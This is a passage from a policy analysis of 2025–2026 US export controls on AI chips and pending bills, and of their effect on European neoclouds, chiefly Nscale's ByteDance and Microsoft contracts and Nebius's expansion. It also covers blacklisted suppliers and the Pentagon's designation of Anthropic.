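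Licensing by negotiation favors buyers with government backing. The UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain. Their governments could offer the US investments and political cooperation in return for chips. A British neocloud that wanted to build in Abu Dhabi also needed a license, but it had much less to offer unless it found a local partner or persuaded the British government to lobby on its behalf.

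The Trump administration was also setting up a program to export complete AI systems. In July 2025, the president ordered the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose packages of chips, data center equipment, AI models, security measures and applications for particular countries. The government could offer loans, guarantees and diplomatic support for the packages it selected. The packages still had to comply with export controls, so one for the UAE needed the same licenses as any other delivery there. European neoclouds that hope to expand abroad could face American competitors with cheaper, government-backed financing as a result of the program.

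### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, to approved customers in China. The US government would receive 25% of the proceeds. BIS issued the rule for these sales on January 13, 2026, and it took effect two days later. Applications qualify for case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is how quickly a chip can read stored data, and it often limits how fast the chip runs large models.

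Covington lists a volume limit among the conditions that an exporter must meet. The total TPP of the chips an exporter sends to China and Macau under its license may be at most 50% of the total TPP of the identical chips it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Because the chips are identical, the same 50% limit applies to their number. A company that has sold 600,000 H200s for use in the United States could send up to 300,000 to China. H200s in Norway do not raise the limit, even if they belong to an American cloud company.

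The exporter must also certify that there are enough of the chips in the United States to fill American orders without delay. It must show that production for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, or a representative sample, before export. Companies based in China or another D:5 country may not control the laboratory.

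The license also requires the Chinese customer to check its own customers, protect its site and deny military users remote access to the chips. The exporter must tell BIS about any planned cloud users from China, Russia or six other places. If the Chinese customer rents out computing power, it may not pass AI model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to anyone the license does not cover.

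European buyers receive no such protection. An exporter would break its promise to BIS if an order from Shanghai delayed an American neocloud's H200s, but not if it delayed a Norwegian neocloud's. The effect on Europe was probably small, because large European projects mostly wanted Blackwell chips, which exporters could not send to China under this rule.

The Chinese government also discouraged purchases. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) cites reports that Chinese customs had stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told companies to buy them only when necessary. The US administration still approved very large sales to Chinese companies, according to Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that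 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licenses by December 2026.

### The 25% tariff and chips bound for Europe

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its share of sales to China as a 25% import tariff. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, and the exporter has to bring them into the United States for the laboratory test before sending them on to China. The tariff is due when the chips enter the United States. Trump imposed it in a proclamation of January 14, 2026, which does not list shipment to China as a condition.

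Mayer Brown gives the two ranges of chips that the tariff covers. The first is a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second is a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200. The ranges are so narrow that they fit the H200 and AMD's MI325X and leave out most other data center chips, as the manufacturers' figures show:

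| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review for China | 25% tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | Possible | No |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Possible | Yes |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Possible | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | No | No |
| B300 | 56,000 to 60,000 | about 8,000 | No | No |

A GB300 rack for Europe therefore does not incur this tariff, even if it passes through the United States. An H200 server does not incur it either if the manufacturer ships it straight from Taiwan to Norway, because it is never imported into the United States. But if a distributor imports the server into the United States and then sells it to a customer in Oslo, Mayer Brown expects the tariff to apply, which would be $75,000 on a server worth $300,000.

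American users of the same server can often avoid the tariff. The proclamation exempts imports for US data centers, which it defines as facilities with more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. It also exempts imports for several other purposes, including use by startups, research and the public sector. A European neocloud that wants H200s can avoid the tariff too, but it may have to turn down stock already in an American warehouse and wait for a direct delivery.

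### The GAIN AI Act and priority for American buyers

Some members of Congress wanted to go further and write permanent priority for American buyers into law. Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* on November 6, 2025, with five cosponsors, including Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer. Under the bill, a company that wanted to sell advanced chips to China or another "country of concern" would first have to offer them publicly to Americans. American buyers would have 15 business days to ask for the chips, and the seller would have to give them preference.

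The seller would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for the same or comparable chips, and that it did not expect the sale to cause one in the next 12 months. BIS would have to refuse the license if the seller did not provide this certification.

An earlier version caused alarm abroad because it seemed to give American customers priority over all others. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* described it that way in September 2025. But the amendment printed in the Congressional Record (2025) required the certification only for sales to arms-embargoed countries and countries of concern, so a sale to Norway would not have needed it.

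The November bill could still have hurt European buyers indirectly. If chips were scarce, a manufacturer that wanted to sell to China would have had a strong reason to fill all its American orders first, while a backlog of European orders would not have counted against it. The manufacturer would also have had to certify that it did not offer foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans, which could have made it harder for a large neocloud in Europe to negotiate a discount.

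The bill would also exempt "trusted United States persons" from some license requirements in countries outside the list of concern, as long as they owned and controlled the chips. American cloud companies could apply for this status, but European companies could not. Applicants would have to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, and owners based mainly in countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company.

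MacKenzie, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, argued for the bill on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He pointed out that Nvidia was developing another chip for China, the B30A, that was more powerful than the H100. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that the bill would damage the global market for American chips. Sales abroad help pay for the next generation of chips, but the bill's opponents would have to show that much of this income depends on countries of concern.

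The Senate included the GAIN AI provisions in the annual defense bill it passed in October 2025 by 77 votes to 20, according to MeriTalk. Nvidia lobbied against them with White House support, and Congress removed them before the bill became law. They are not among the chip measures in the House's final defense bill of December 2026 either.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act* would give BIS explicit authority over cloud computing. It would apply when a foreign person uses an item subject to US jurisdiction over a network from a different location, and the commerce secretary finds that the use could seriously threaten US national security or foreign policy. The bill covers reckless and negligent access as well as deliberate access. The authority would extend beyond Chinese customers, since a customer in Oslo who rents an Nvidia chip in Narvik is also a foreign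 person under the bill's definition.

The Norwegian customer would not necessarily need a license. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that BIS would first have to decide which items, users and purposes to control. A Senate version of the bill gives examples, such as training models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The firm advised cloud companies to check their contracts in case a customer lost access while waiting for a license.

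The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, after an earlier version had stalled in the Senate in 2024. Republican Mike Lawler sponsored it, and Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill in the Senate. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favors a tougher policy toward China, endorsed the legislation as a way to close the "cloud-computing loophole". According to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026), technology companies expected higher costs and worried about privacy because they would have to check and monitor their users more closely.

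BIS adopted its own remote-access rule in November 2026, before the bill became law. McCormick had argued that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign companies train models on American chips remotely. BIS avoided this problem by controlling how the data center uses its chips, but a law would make its authority clearer. Some of McCormick's language on remote access went into another bill, the AI Overwatch Act.

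### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act could matter more to most European operators than either of the other bills because it applies regardless of the customer. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Republican Bill Huizenga introduced in the House in May 2025, would require covered chips to have a way of verifying their location before anyone exports, reexports or transfers them, including chips in a new rack shipped from Taiwan to Norway.

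One method of locating a chip measures how long it takes to respond to a signal from a server whose location is known. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second. If a chip responds to a server in Oslo within 5 milliseconds, it can be no more than 500 kilometers away by cable, so it can't be in Shanghai. A slow response doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because congestion or an indirect route can also cause a delay. The method can usually confirm that a chip is in the right region, but it doesn't identify who is using it.

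The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to introduce the requirement. In July, the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended this to one year. It also changed the wording so that the mechanism had to secure the chip but didn't have to be part of it, which would leave more room for software. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

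Nvidia opposed mandatory tracking in 2025, warning that built-in controls could create security weaknesses. Faisal reported that Warren, who supports the bill, told the Senate that every chip leaving the United States "should be tagged". By then, the bill allowed either location tracking or monitoring of a company's inventory. Nvidia had also just announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its tracking software, so many European operators may face tracking even if the bill does not pass.

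### The defense bill of December 2026

Supporters of stricter controls tried again to use the annual defense bill in 2026. In July, lawmakers added to the bill the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. The Chinese government protested, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or weaken the provisions, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*.

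The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Lawmakers who objected to H200 sales could use this power to reverse much of the January policy. A German neocloud could still order B300s without a license, but its Chinese competitors would have even less chance of getting them.

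The lobbying became less effective in November, after allegations that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that lawmakers and advocates now thought new controls were more likely. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott, whose approval the sponsors still needed, agreed to include all three measures.

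The new export controls were in the House's final version of the defense bill on December 9, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Even if the bill becomes law, the Commerce Department will have to decide what kind of tracking to require. Until then, European operators will not know whether they need different hardware or only new software.

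## 2025 to autumn 2026: what European neoclouds ordered and whom they rented it to

Nscale and Nebius, two of Europe's largest neoclouds, did not need US licenses to equip their European sites with Nvidia's newest chips in 2025 and most of 2026. Both grew by signing multi-year contracts with American technology companies and planned to build much of their new capacity in the United States. But Nscale's first large tenant was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

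### ByteDance's chips in Norway

Nscale, a London company, grew out of an Australian cryptocurrency miner called Arkon Energy and took its present name in May 2024. Its 2024 revenue was $19.1 million (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). In April 2025, Bloomberg's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025) reported that the company was trying to raise about $2.7 billion on the basis of a pending partnership with ByteDance. GuruFocus' *Startup Nscale Aims for $2.7 Billion AI Play* reported an expected $2 billion contract for GB200 chips (the generation before the GB300) in Norway. ByteDance confirmed the talks but indicated that the $2 billion figure might be too high.

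Nscale signed a much smaller contract in May 2025 with Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Spring agreed to rent 2,304 B200 chips at Nscale's data center in Glomfjord, on the coast of northern Norway. The chips have an aggregate TPP of about 83 million, about the same as 19 GB300 racks.

Nscale bought the chips using a $105 million loan, with Macquarie Bank as agent. The parties signed the loan agreement on June 12, 2025, and revised it in September, according to *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026). The loan came to about $45,600 per chip, which probably covered most of the purchase price. The agreement names Spring's rental contract and required Nscale to monitor how the chips were used.

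Spring provided about $24 million of Nscale's $33 million revenue in 2025, or 73%. Neither the loan agreement nor Nscale's stock market prospectus mentions ByteDance. The Financial Times linked Spring to ByteDance in September 2026, citing people close to Nscale and company records in Singapore. Seglsten (2026), in *Tiktok-eier utnytter smutthull ved Nscales datasenter i Norge*, reports that Apple's and Google's app stores list Spring as the developer of two ByteDance products, the AI coding tool Trae and Dola, an AI assistant for markets outside China.

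### Why the contract was legal

Nscale, a British company, bought the B200s and kept them in its data center. Spring received only computing power over a network, which BIS considered outside the EAR. If Spring had bought the chips itself, the headquarters test would have required a license even for a delivery to Norway.

The main limit was BIS's warning, issued the same month as the contract, about tenants that train models for military or weapons purposes. The lenders also had reason to want monitoring, because a license requirement could have interrupted the payments that secured their loan.

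### Why ByteDance rented abroad and Nscale accepted

ByteDance had few good ways to obtain Nvidia chips of its own. By May 2025 it needed a license to import even the H20 into China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) reported that the US government was willing in early 2026 to let ByteDance buy H200s, but that Nvidia had not accepted the conditions, which included checks on Chinese customers. In Norway, ByteDance could use a newer chip without waiting for a license. A European data center was also a reasonable place to run products such as Dola for users outside China.

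The contract solved a problem for Nscale that every new neocloud faces. Lenders want to see a customer before they finance chips, and large customers prefer a provider that already has chips running. Nscale was about a year old and had little to show either group. US export controls helped Nscale get started because ByteDance, which could pay but could not buy the same chips for itself, had a reason to deal with an unproven company.

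Nscale's total debt at the end of 2025 was only $78.9 million, so the loan for the Glomfjord chips probably accounted for most of it. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, writes that the ByteDance deal helped Nscale win its later contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic. This is plausible because Nscale could then show that it had a working cluster and had secured a loan. But Microsoft was short of computing capacity in 2025 and was also signing with other neoclouds, so it might have signed with Nscale anyway.

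### Nscale's sites for Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft became the main customer for Nscale's next group of sites. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, lists about 104,000 GB300s for Microsoft in Texas, 52,000 in Norway and 12,600 in Portugal. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* describes a further 23,000 at Loughton, near London, which Nscale planned to switch on in the last quarter of 2026. Together with the ByteDance chips and a later campus for Anthropic, the plans looked like this:

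| Site | Power | Chips | Main customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glomfjord, Norway | 30 MW, with 60 MW planned | 2,304 B200s under the 2025 contract | ByteDance |
| Narvik, Norway | 230 MW planned, then another 290 MW | 52,000 GB300s | Microsoft |
| Loughton, England | 50 MW, later 90 MW | 23,000 GB300s | Microsoft |
| Portugal | about 24 MW (estimate) | 12,600 GB300s | Microsoft |
| Ward County, Texas | about 200 MW (estimate) | 104,000 GB300s | Microsoft |
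| Monarch, West Virginia | 2 GW in 2028, possibly more than 8 GW by 2031 | Vera Rubin | Anthropic |

The two estimates assume that a GB300 rack draws about 137 kilowatts, as in the earlier calculation for Portugal, and leave out cooling.

Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker first announced the Narvik project in July 2025 as Stargate Norway, with OpenAI as the anchor customer and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Aker put in $285 million in cash and land for 9.3% of Nscale, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). By August 2026, Nscale had raised the money for a 108-megawatt data center at Narvik. That is enough power for about 57,000 GB300-class chips, which would cover the 52,000 planned for Microsoft but is far below the original target.

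The largest contract, worth up to $44.6 billion, came on August 25, 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent capacity at Monarch, a campus that Nscale is developing in West Virginia. Microsoft's contracts are worth up to $43.8 billion and run until December 2033, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). The two customers account for about 85% of the $103.4 billion in contracts that Nscale reported at the end of August. Four weeks before that total became public, the reported figure was $51 billion. *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that most of the increase came from the Anthropic deal, which Microsoft and Google had both turned down.

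These contracts moved the center of Nscale's business to the United States. In early August, the company had about 289,000 chips running or under contract, of which 194,000 were Vera Rubins, the generation after the GB300, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*. The remaining 95,000 or so older chips slightly exceeded the 90,000 planned for the European sites, so Nscale had probably switched the Texas order from GB300s to Vera Rubins. The Anthropic contract raised the total to 461,000 chips, about a fifth of them in Europe if the plans there had not changed.

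Nscale does not need an export license to install and use chips in West Virginia, because they are never exported from the United States. Norway required no license either, so avoiding one was hardly the main reason for choosing the West Virginia site. The site, Monarch, could provide far more power than any of Nscale's European sites and was to have its own gas-fired power plant.

ByteDance remained important to Nscale's current income for longer than one would expect from the new contracts. Dina cites Fortune's finding that one unnamed customer still provided 52% of Nscale's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $73 million. If that customer was ByteDance, it paid Nscale three times as much in those six months as in the whole of 2025. Nscale was also still expanding Glomfjord for ByteDance in October 2026.

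### How much of this Nscale had financed

Most of the $103.4 billion depended on data centers that Nscale had yet to build. Contracts worth $2.6 billion were active at the end of August, and about 25,000 of the 461,000 chips were running. Customers generally pay once the machines are in service, so Nscale had to finance construction first.

It raised that money in steps:

| Date | Amount | Form | Purpose |
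|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $105 million | Loan | B200s at Glomfjord |
| September 2025 | $1.1 billion | Shares | General expansion |
| February 2026 | $1.4 billion | Loan secured on chips | Chips for signed contracts in Europe |
| March 2026 | $2 billion | Shares | General expansion |
| July 2026 | $900 million | Revolving credit | General expansion |
| August 2026 | $790 million | Project loan | Narvik data center |
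| August 2026 | about $3 billion | Two loans | Chips and equipment in Texas and North Carolina |
| September 2026 | $3.36 billion | Convertible financing | General expansion |

Investors in convertible financing can later exchange what the company owes them for shares.

The February loan was a "delayed draw" loan, so Nscale could borrow in stages as it installed the hardware. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* names the investment firms Pimco, Blue Owl and LuminArx as the loan's main lenders. It was tied to contracts customers had already signed, much as the Glomfjord loan had relied on Spring.

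Banks were more willing to finance the building at Narvik. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026) lists ABN AMRO, DNB and Nordea among the arrangers, and Norway's state export lender also took part. The $790 million loan comes to about $7.3 million per megawatt, which might pay for a building with power and cooling but not for the chips. At the Glomfjord rate of $45,600 per chip, 52,000 chips would cost another $2.4 billion. The agreement also allows a second $790 million to add 115 megawatts, but Nscale describes this part as uncommitted, meaning the banks have not promised to lend it.

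Monarch is much harder to finance. When Nscale filed its prospectus on September 18, 2026, it had no binding commitments to fund the Anthropic contract. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that an amended version from November 12 put the additional funding needed at $30 billion or more. That is about two thirds of the most Anthropic would pay over the whole contract and more than twice the table's total. Anthropic can also cancel part of the agreement if Nscale misses a delivery deadline.

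By November, Nscale's contracts had grown to $105.8 billion, of which $6.4 billion was active. Its debt had risen from $137 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September. It had lost $1.69 billion in nine months on revenue of $307.5 million. The contracts have so far persuaded lenders to finance Nscale and may continue to do so, but the company needs far more financing before most of the rent arrives.

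### Nebius in Finland, Britain and the United States

Nebius, which has its headquarters at Schiphol, near Amsterdam, was the parent company of the Russian search engine Yandex until it sold its Russian businesses in 2024. The sale matters because a Russian parent company would have subjected Nebius to the headquarters test.

Like Nscale, Nebius relied on large American customers. In September 2025 it announced a contract with Microsoft worth $17.4 billion to $19.4 billion. Meta signed a five-year contract worth about $3 billion in November, and later another for up to $27 billion. By June 2026, Nebius had more than $45 billion in long-term contracts, according to S&P Global (2026), and aimed to secure more than 4 gigawatts of power by the end of the year.

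Much of Nebius's European expansion is in Finland, where it already runs a data center at Mäntsälä, north of Helsinki. In August 2026 it announced a second one there with up to 70 megawatts, due to start operating in 2027. Its largest European site will be at Lappeenranta, near the Russian border. The three Finnish sites will total 455 megawatts, according to ServerNews' *Nebius наращивает мощности в Европе* (2026). Nebius is also developing 240 megawatts at Béthune in northern France and plans to spend about £1.7 billion at four sites in Britain. Its American projects include a data center near Kansas City and a gigawatt-scale site in Pennsylvania.

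In a smaller project, Nebius is renting 22 megawatts in a data center at Hüüru, outside Tallinn. Filled with GB300 racks, that space would hold about 11,500 chips and use up almost 90% of the three-year quota that the AI Diffusion Rule had set for Estonia before BIS shelved the rule. Nebius might have avoided the quota by obtaining trusted status from BIS, but under the rules of August 2026 it needed neither trusted status nor room in a quota.

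Nebius is further along than Nscale in turning contracts into revenue. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $980.8 million, almost seven times the figure a year earlier, and its net loss was only $37.5 million, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026). But it still needs a lot of outside capital. It expects to invest about $27 billion in 2026 and $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027, according to Yicai's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026).

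Nebius's best-known customers are American and include Microsoft, Meta and the AI developer Reflection. It therefore appears to have had less to lose than Nscale from a rule against renting to Chinese companies, though it would have to check who owns its many smaller customers.

### Power, money and chips as limits

In Europe, construction and power limited these companies more than export rules did. Nebius said in November 2025 that with more capacity it could have signed a larger first contract with Meta. Its chief executive, Arkady Volozh, wrote in a letter quoted in Oninvest's *Nebius closed a $3 billion deal with Meta* that the capacity it could bring online was "the only real constraint" on revenue growth that year. A year later, Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reported that the company was still struggling with late data centers.

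Nscale had a similar problem at Glomfjord. It had a customer, ByteDance, and could legally buy the chips, but in October 2026 the expansion was six months behind schedule because of leaks in the cooling system, local regulations and construction delays. Nscale's contracts include penalties for such delays.

Electricity was the next limit in Texas. The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers* reports that Nscale's landlord, Ionic, had agreed to supply another 89 megawatts if they became available, but needed regulatory approval and would pay no penalty if it failed to deliver. At Monarch, the first 2 gigawatts should be ready in the first half of 2028. Nscale must raise the money for the chips and much of the campus before then, so finance was the more immediate obstacle in autumn 2026.

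It is harder to tell how much chip supply limited these plans. Both companies rely on Nvidia for chips, and a late delivery could leave a finished building empty, but the delays at Glomfjord had other causes. Nvidia had an interest in Nscale's success because it had committed $2 billion to the September financing. Yet Nscale told investors that Nvidia did not have to give it "priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products".

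That dependence became more worrying on November 12, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Investors expected Nvidia to make fewer deals. The Information, as cited by Dina, reported that deals at Nscale and Firmus, another Nvidia-backed AI infrastructure company, depended on Nvidia continuing to invest at its previous pace.

Export rules were the immediate limit in the Gulf, where G42 and Humain had to wait for US approval of their GB300s. A European neocloud could place the same order as soon as it had the money and somewhere to put the racks. This gave European sites an advantage over Gulf sites until November 2026.

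### What investors learned about export controls

Nebius' *Form 20-F* (2025), its annual report to US regulators, discusses export controls mainly as a supply risk. Nebius bought its AI chips from Nvidia and warned that tariffs, sanctions and export controls could affect their price and availability. It filed the report on April 30, 2025, two weeks before companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule.

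The report also mentions a risk from a BIS proposal to require cloud companies to verify the identity and ultimate owners of their foreign customers and to report on them. Nebius said it was following the proposal. It also warned that its Russian past could still cause difficulties, even though it no longer had employees, operations or revenue in Russia.

Nscale's exposure was more concentrated. Spring, a company owned by ByteDance, provided most of its revenue in 2025. Nscale's September 2026 prospectus warned that losing one or a few of its top customers would hurt the business, but it did not name Spring. An investor could find the name in the loan agreement, which Nscale had filed as an exhibit to an earlier draft, but would also have had to learn that ByteDance owned Spring to understand the export-control risk.

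This information mattered even while the contract was legal. The House of Representatives had already passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, so a rule change was a foreseeable risk. A restriction on Chinese tenants would have had little effect on the value of Nscale's contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic, but it could have cut off much of the revenue the company was already earning. In November, after BIS issued its remote-access rule, Bloomberg reported that Nscale would need a license to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland (Faisal, 2026, *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*).

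## Blacklisted companies as suppliers, customers and tenants

Nscale has to apply for a license to keep serving ByteDance because ByteDance is headquartered in China. US agencies also restrict dealings with particular companies by name. Such a company may be a buyer of a European neocloud's old chips, its tenant or the maker of its servers, and the consequences differ in each case. Most of the named companies are Chinese, but in March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, an American AI developer, as a risk to its supply chain.

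### What each list forbids

| Measure | Who decides | What it restricts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | BIS and other agencies | Supplying goods, software or technology to the listed organization | Zhipu, Inspur |
| List of Chinese military companies | Pentagon | The Pentagon's purchases from the listed company | Tencent, added in January 2025 |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Pentagon or another agency | Use of the company's products in government contracts | Anthropic |

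Only the Entity List limits exports. For most Chinese organizations on it, the license requirement covers everything subject to the EAR. A Norwegian neocloud would need a license to sell Zhipu a B300 or even an old American network switch. The requirement also applies if the listed organization is an intermediary or the end user, but not to purchases from a listed organization.

Until November 2026, a listed company could in principle rent chips it could not buy, as long as the provider sent it no controlled software or technology. The provider risked being blacklisted if the tenant trained military AI. The November rule covers large rentals to any company based in China, whether or not BIS has listed it.

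The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, created under the 2021 defense act, restricts the Pentagon's own spending. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies. From June 30, 2027, it also may not buy their products through other suppliers. A neocloud in Norway does not need a license to deal with a company merely because the company is on this list. But if the neocloud hopes to sell computing to the US military, it should check who made its servers and network equipment.

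Supply-chain-risk designations also concern government purchases. Congress created them so that agencies could exclude suppliers whose products might allow sabotage or spying.

### Zhipu and Inspur

In January 2025, BIS added Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM language models, and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, saying they were advancing China's military modernization by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business. A year later, it announced that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei chips.

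The listing added little to the restrictions on Nvidia's best chips, because Zhipu already needed a license for them under the headquarters test. It mainly made everything else harder to buy, including ordinary American servers and software.

Inspur is one of the world's largest server makers, so a neocloud is more likely to deal with it as a supplier. BIS listed the parent company, Inspur Group, in March 2023 for acquiring and trying to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernization. BIS did not list the subsidiary that makes most of the group's servers until March 2025, when it added that subsidiary and five other Inspur units for contributing to the development of supercomputers for military use. Five of the six are in China and one is in Taiwan.

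### The suspended rule on affiliates

For two years, Inspur's main server business was not on the Entity List, although its parent was. An entry normally covers only the organization it names, so a legally separate subsidiary can keep buying. The seller should treat the connection to the parent as a warning sign, but does not need a license for that reason alone.

The affiliates rule, which BIS published on September 30, 2025, extends the restrictions on a listed organization to any foreign company in which it owns at least 50%, directly or through other companies. The stakes of several listed owners are added together. If one listed company holds 30% of a server maker and another holds 20%, the server maker falls under the same license requirements as they do. A seller that knows a company has a listed owner must determine the size of the stake or apply for a license.

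BIS suspended the rule for one year on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027. The Chinese government made a matching concession in November 2026, when it suspended for another two months its April 2025 ban on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses to 16 American organizations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also links the American extension to the truce.

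As of December 2026, the affiliates rule is suspended, but it is due to return within weeks unless BIS extends the suspension again. Whether BIS does so probably depends more on the trade talks than on what the affected companies do. The text of the rule could also change, because BIS says it will consider the public comments in later rulemaking.

### The servers at Glomfjord

Faisal reports that the Financial Times identified Aivres and Kaytus as suppliers for Nscale's data center in Glomfjord, Norway. Aivres is based in California and Kaytus in Singapore. Both are Inspur subsidiaries, and BIS has not listed either by name.

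Nscale did not need a license to buy from Aivres and Kaytus, because the Entity List restricts sales to listed companies, not purchases from them. But a server maker must first get the chips from Nvidia, and that delivery can require a license. If Kaytus's ultimate parent is in China, the headquarters test applies to any advanced chips it receives outside the United States. Aivres can receive chips inside the United States, where the delivery is not an export, and then ship finished servers to Norway. It is unclear which route Nscale's B200s took.

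The chips' route to the factory matters to the buyer because the EAR also forbid anyone to buy, use or service an item that they know was exported illegally. A neocloud can therefore break the rules without exporting anything itself. If its supplier belongs to a blacklisted group, it would be sensible to ask for proof of how the chips reached the factory.

Kaytus would face more restrictions if the affiliates rule returned and blacklisted Inspur companies owned at least half of it. The license requirement would then extend from advanced chips to everything subject to the EAR, including many spare parts. Kaytus might struggle to honor warranties, and its customers would need a license to send it a faulty American switch. The rule would affect Aivres less, since it covers only foreign affiliates.

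In a November 2026 regulatory filing, Nscale disclosed that it was reviewing its ties to an unnamed company on a US trade blacklist. Inspur fits the description, but Nscale has not confirmed that it meant Inspur. The disclosure came after Nscale had filed its prospectus and in the same month that BIS restricted rentals to Nscale's best-known Chinese customer, so investors had reason to ask both who had supplied the equipment and who was renting it.

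### Megaspeed and the limits of checking a list

Searching the Entity List doesn't help much when the buyer is the intermediary. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, which bought Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia. Some of the chips may have gone on to China, and US policymakers are looking into the company's possible ties to the Chinese government. These suspicions do not establish how many chips, if any, were diverted.

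This kind of diversion is hard to detect from the paperwork. A data center company can order chips for a country where it may lawfully install them, name itself as the user and take delivery. It can then move some of the chips across a border, or sell them to someone who will. The seller may have checked every name on the order and found no problem. If 1% of $12 billion in hardware were diverted, it would be worth $120 million, more than Nscale borrowed to buy the chips at Glomfjord.

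Such cases burden honest neoclouds. Like the companies that arouse suspicion, many of them are young, grow very quickly and place orders far larger than their past revenue. If more diversion comes to light, Nvidia and its server makers will want more evidence that the chips are still where the buyer installed them.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began over contract terms. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

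On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company. The Pentagon followed with two formal designations dated March 3. One was under Section 3252 of Title 10, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The other was under Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which applies across the government.

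Hegseth's announcement was the most threatening part for data center operators. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing to Anthropic and work for the US military. If the Pentagon had enforced his words literally, the three companies would have had to choose between the two customers, and so would any European neocloud with a military contract.

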